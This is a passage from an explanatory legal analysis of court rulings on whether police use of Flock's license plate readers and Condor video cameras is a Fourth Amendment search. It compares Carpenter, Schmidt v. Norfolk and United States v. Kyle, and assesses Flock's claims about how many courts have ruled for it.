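The table compares these cases with two rulings on plate readers from 2026.

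| Case | What police could see | Period | Amount of data | Did the court find a search? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Carpenter* | A phone's location, indoors and out | 127 days from the main carrier | About 101 points a day | Yes |
| *Beautiful Struggle* | Almost anyone outdoors in Baltimore | 45 days | Near-continuous in daylight, when the planes flew | Yes |
| *Schmidt* | Cars passing 75 groups of cameras | 21 days | Two to three plate reads a day | No |
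| *United States v. Kyle* | A car passing cameras in several states | About a month | More than 50 sightings, or nearly two a day | Yes |

### The Norfolk rulings

In *Commonwealth v. Bell* in 2024, a state trial judge in Norfolk ruled against warrantless use of Flock's plate readers. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* calls *Bell* the only case with that result and says several courts, including the Virginia Court of Appeals, have since rejected it.

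The appeals court did so in *Commonwealth v. Church* on October 14, 2025. It held that Flock's cameras had "simply" taken pictures of a car and its plate on Norfolk's public streets, so police didn't need a warrant to look at them. Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* says that this removed the only adverse decision in the country. But the appeals court reversed the trial judge in Church's own case, so there must have been at least two adverse decisions.

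The federal suit at first looked more promising for Flock's critics. In February 2025 Davis refused to dismiss it, writing that a reasonable person could believe the Norfolk system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the two drivers. At that stage he had to assume the drivers' account of the facts was true. He ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, once he had the evidence.

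Davis's main reason was that the cameras don't collect enough to show the whole of anyone's movements. *Carpenter* involved 30 to 50 times as many data points a day, and the Baltimore planes filmed people wherever they went outdoors. Another reason was that plate readers don't follow drivers after they leave their cars. He wrote that plate readers might one day become intrusive enough to break the rule, but that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

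That is a victory for Flock, but it doesn't support the company's claim that plate readers "cannot track vehicles". Davis wrote that the cameras "plainly permit rudimentary 'tracking'" on days when they capture a car at least twice. He also accepted that they can sometimes roughly reconstruct a route or connect a car with a particular church. He concluded that police can do this much without a warrant. A detective who follows a suspect for an afternoon doesn't usually need a warrant either, but is still tracking the suspect.

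The drivers also argued that police can fill the gaps between sightings with other information. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" theory. He reasoned that the more work officers have to do to complete a route, the less the cameras can be said to have recorded it. This is persuasive when an officer has to interview neighbors or watch a house, but less so if one company sells both the cameras and software, such as Nova, that fills the gaps. Davis didn't have to consider that problem because he limited his ruling to the features Norfolk was using.

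The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13. A week later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and advocacy group, filed a supporting brief. It argues, much like the jigsaw theory, that police can combine plate data with other data to infer people's identities. ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes another supporting brief, which emphasizes how separate location points accumulate in connected databases. The case was still pending on October 8, according to *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026).

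### How the courts came to disagree

The Supreme Court ruled on location data again while the Norfolk appeal was under way, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026) that police conduct a search when they ask Google for the location histories of phones near a crime scene. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026), a commentary, highlights the Court's concern that police can now reconstruct people's past movements "at the click of a button". An officer can do something similar with a plate reader database.

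Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* replies that the decision never mentions plate readers and that Google's data covered movements inside homes. Both are correct, but a judge could still apply the same reasoning to cars.

On October 1, in *United States v. Kyle*, Judge Sara Hill ruled that a sheriff's deputy had conducted an unconstitutional search by looking up a car's Flock sightings. The deputy, in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had looked up the car because it had California plates, and found more than 50 sightings across several states in about a month. He later searched the car and found methamphetamine, but Hill threw out the evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, quotes her description of the technology as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement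 practice".

Kyle's car appeared in the databases less often per day than the cars in Norfolk, so the number of sightings can't explain why the two judges disagreed. Hill gave more weight to the reach of the network and to the deputy's ability to look back over a month with almost no justification. She also had *Chatrie* to rely on, which Davis did not. And she was judging an actual lookup, while nobody had looked up the Norfolk drivers.

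Other judges don't have to follow Hill's ruling. The deputy had used two plate reader databases, and a shorter search that covered one town might be lawful even under Hill's reasoning. MacLean and Zwillinger note that she acknowledged plate data is less precise than phone data, and that she separately found the traffic stop had gone on too long.

*Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused in November to exclude Flock evidence and called each record a "snapshot" of a car's location. Lewis wrote that he had to rule on what Flock's system does now, without speculating about its future capabilities.

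Observers disagree about where the law is heading. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases point toward plate readers being unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still face long odds* (2026) points out that a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's plate readers the day after *Kyle*, and that such dismissals are much more typical. So far, Reason's description fits the record better, though a federal appeals court could change that quickly.

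Two federal appeals courts besides the Fourth Circuit have cases before them. At a hearing, the Seventh Circuit's judges seemed doubtful about reviving a challenge to the Illinois State Police's cameras, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*. The Fifth Circuit has *United States v. Brownlee*, an appeal by a man connected to five armed robberies in North Texas. Jones and Freemon (2026), in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*, report that he objects to how police tracked him with Flock cameras.

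### What Flock's count of 30 courts includes

Flock's count of court rulings is plausible, but it covers only plate readers. In its statement on *Church*, the company listed 26 courts: two federal appeals courts, 20 federal district courts and four state appellate courts. Three months later, its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, put the number at over 30, including state trial courts. Haley specifies in the GlobeNewswire press release, *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026), that these courts ruled on "fixed-location ALPRs".

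None of the rulings that Flock and its critics cite in this dispute decides whether police may search video for a person by description. An unreported decision may exist, but Flock's count is not evidence that courts have approved people searches on Condors or FreeForm.

The count also combines rulings on different questions. In *Schmidt*, for example, the drivers could challenge the collection of their records but not police searches of the database, because officers had never looked them up. Davis considered what a search could reveal but didn't rule on an actual one. In *Kyle*, the only problem was an actual lookup.

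Flock also writes in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* that courts have "uniformly" found no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. That claim was already too strong when Flock published it, because the Supreme Court had said in *Carpenter* that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection in public. After *Kyle*, even the narrower claim that courts unanimously approve of warrantless plate searches would be out of date.

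### Why pedestrians could have a stronger case, or a weaker one

Some of the reasons judges give for allowing plate readers don't apply to people on foot. States require cars to display plates publicly, so it's hard to argue that a plate is private, but pedestrians don't have to carry anything similar. Davis also thought it mattered that Norfolk's plate readers lose track of drivers when they get out of their cars, which is when a Condor in a parking lot can start following them.

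Video can also show more than a plate read does, including who someone is walking with, whether they are arguing and how long they stay. The Condor in Brookhaven captured what a rollerblader was watching on his phone. Counting data points, as Davis did, is almost meaningless for video, because a court could count a woman filmed for a minute at 15 frames a second as one sighting or 900.

A court could instead treat a Condor as an ordinary security camera. The Supreme Court said in *Carpenter* that it wasn't questioning such cameras, and the Fourth Circuit said much the same in *Beautiful Struggle*. Davis cites a 2025 case in which police used two pole cameras to watch a man's visits to his girlfriend's business. The judge allowed it because the cameras captured only one part of the man's life.

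Condors are also much rarer than plate readers nationally, which makes it harder to argue that they record the whole of anybody's movements. But some cities have many of them. Albany, Georgia, had 159 Condors, nearly as many as Norfolk had plate readers. If Albany's Condors cover the few streets and parks where most people walk, they could record a pedestrian several times a day.

Police would still have to connect those recordings by the person's appearance. Under Davis's reasoning, that judgment would count as police work, not part of what the cameras recorded, which weakens a pedestrian's case. In Baltimore, the planes had already recorded each dot's path, and police mainly had to identify the person. With separate Condors, police would also have to piece together the path.

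That difference would shrink if Flock's software matched people across cameras automatically. Davis noted that a city with a plate reader on every street corner might raise the same concerns as GPS tracking. A dense network of Condors that assembled a pedestrian's route would resemble Baltimore's planes even more closely, and its pictures would be far clearer than the planes' blurred dots.

Even a ruling in favor of pedestrians would not stop private businesses from searching their own video, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government.
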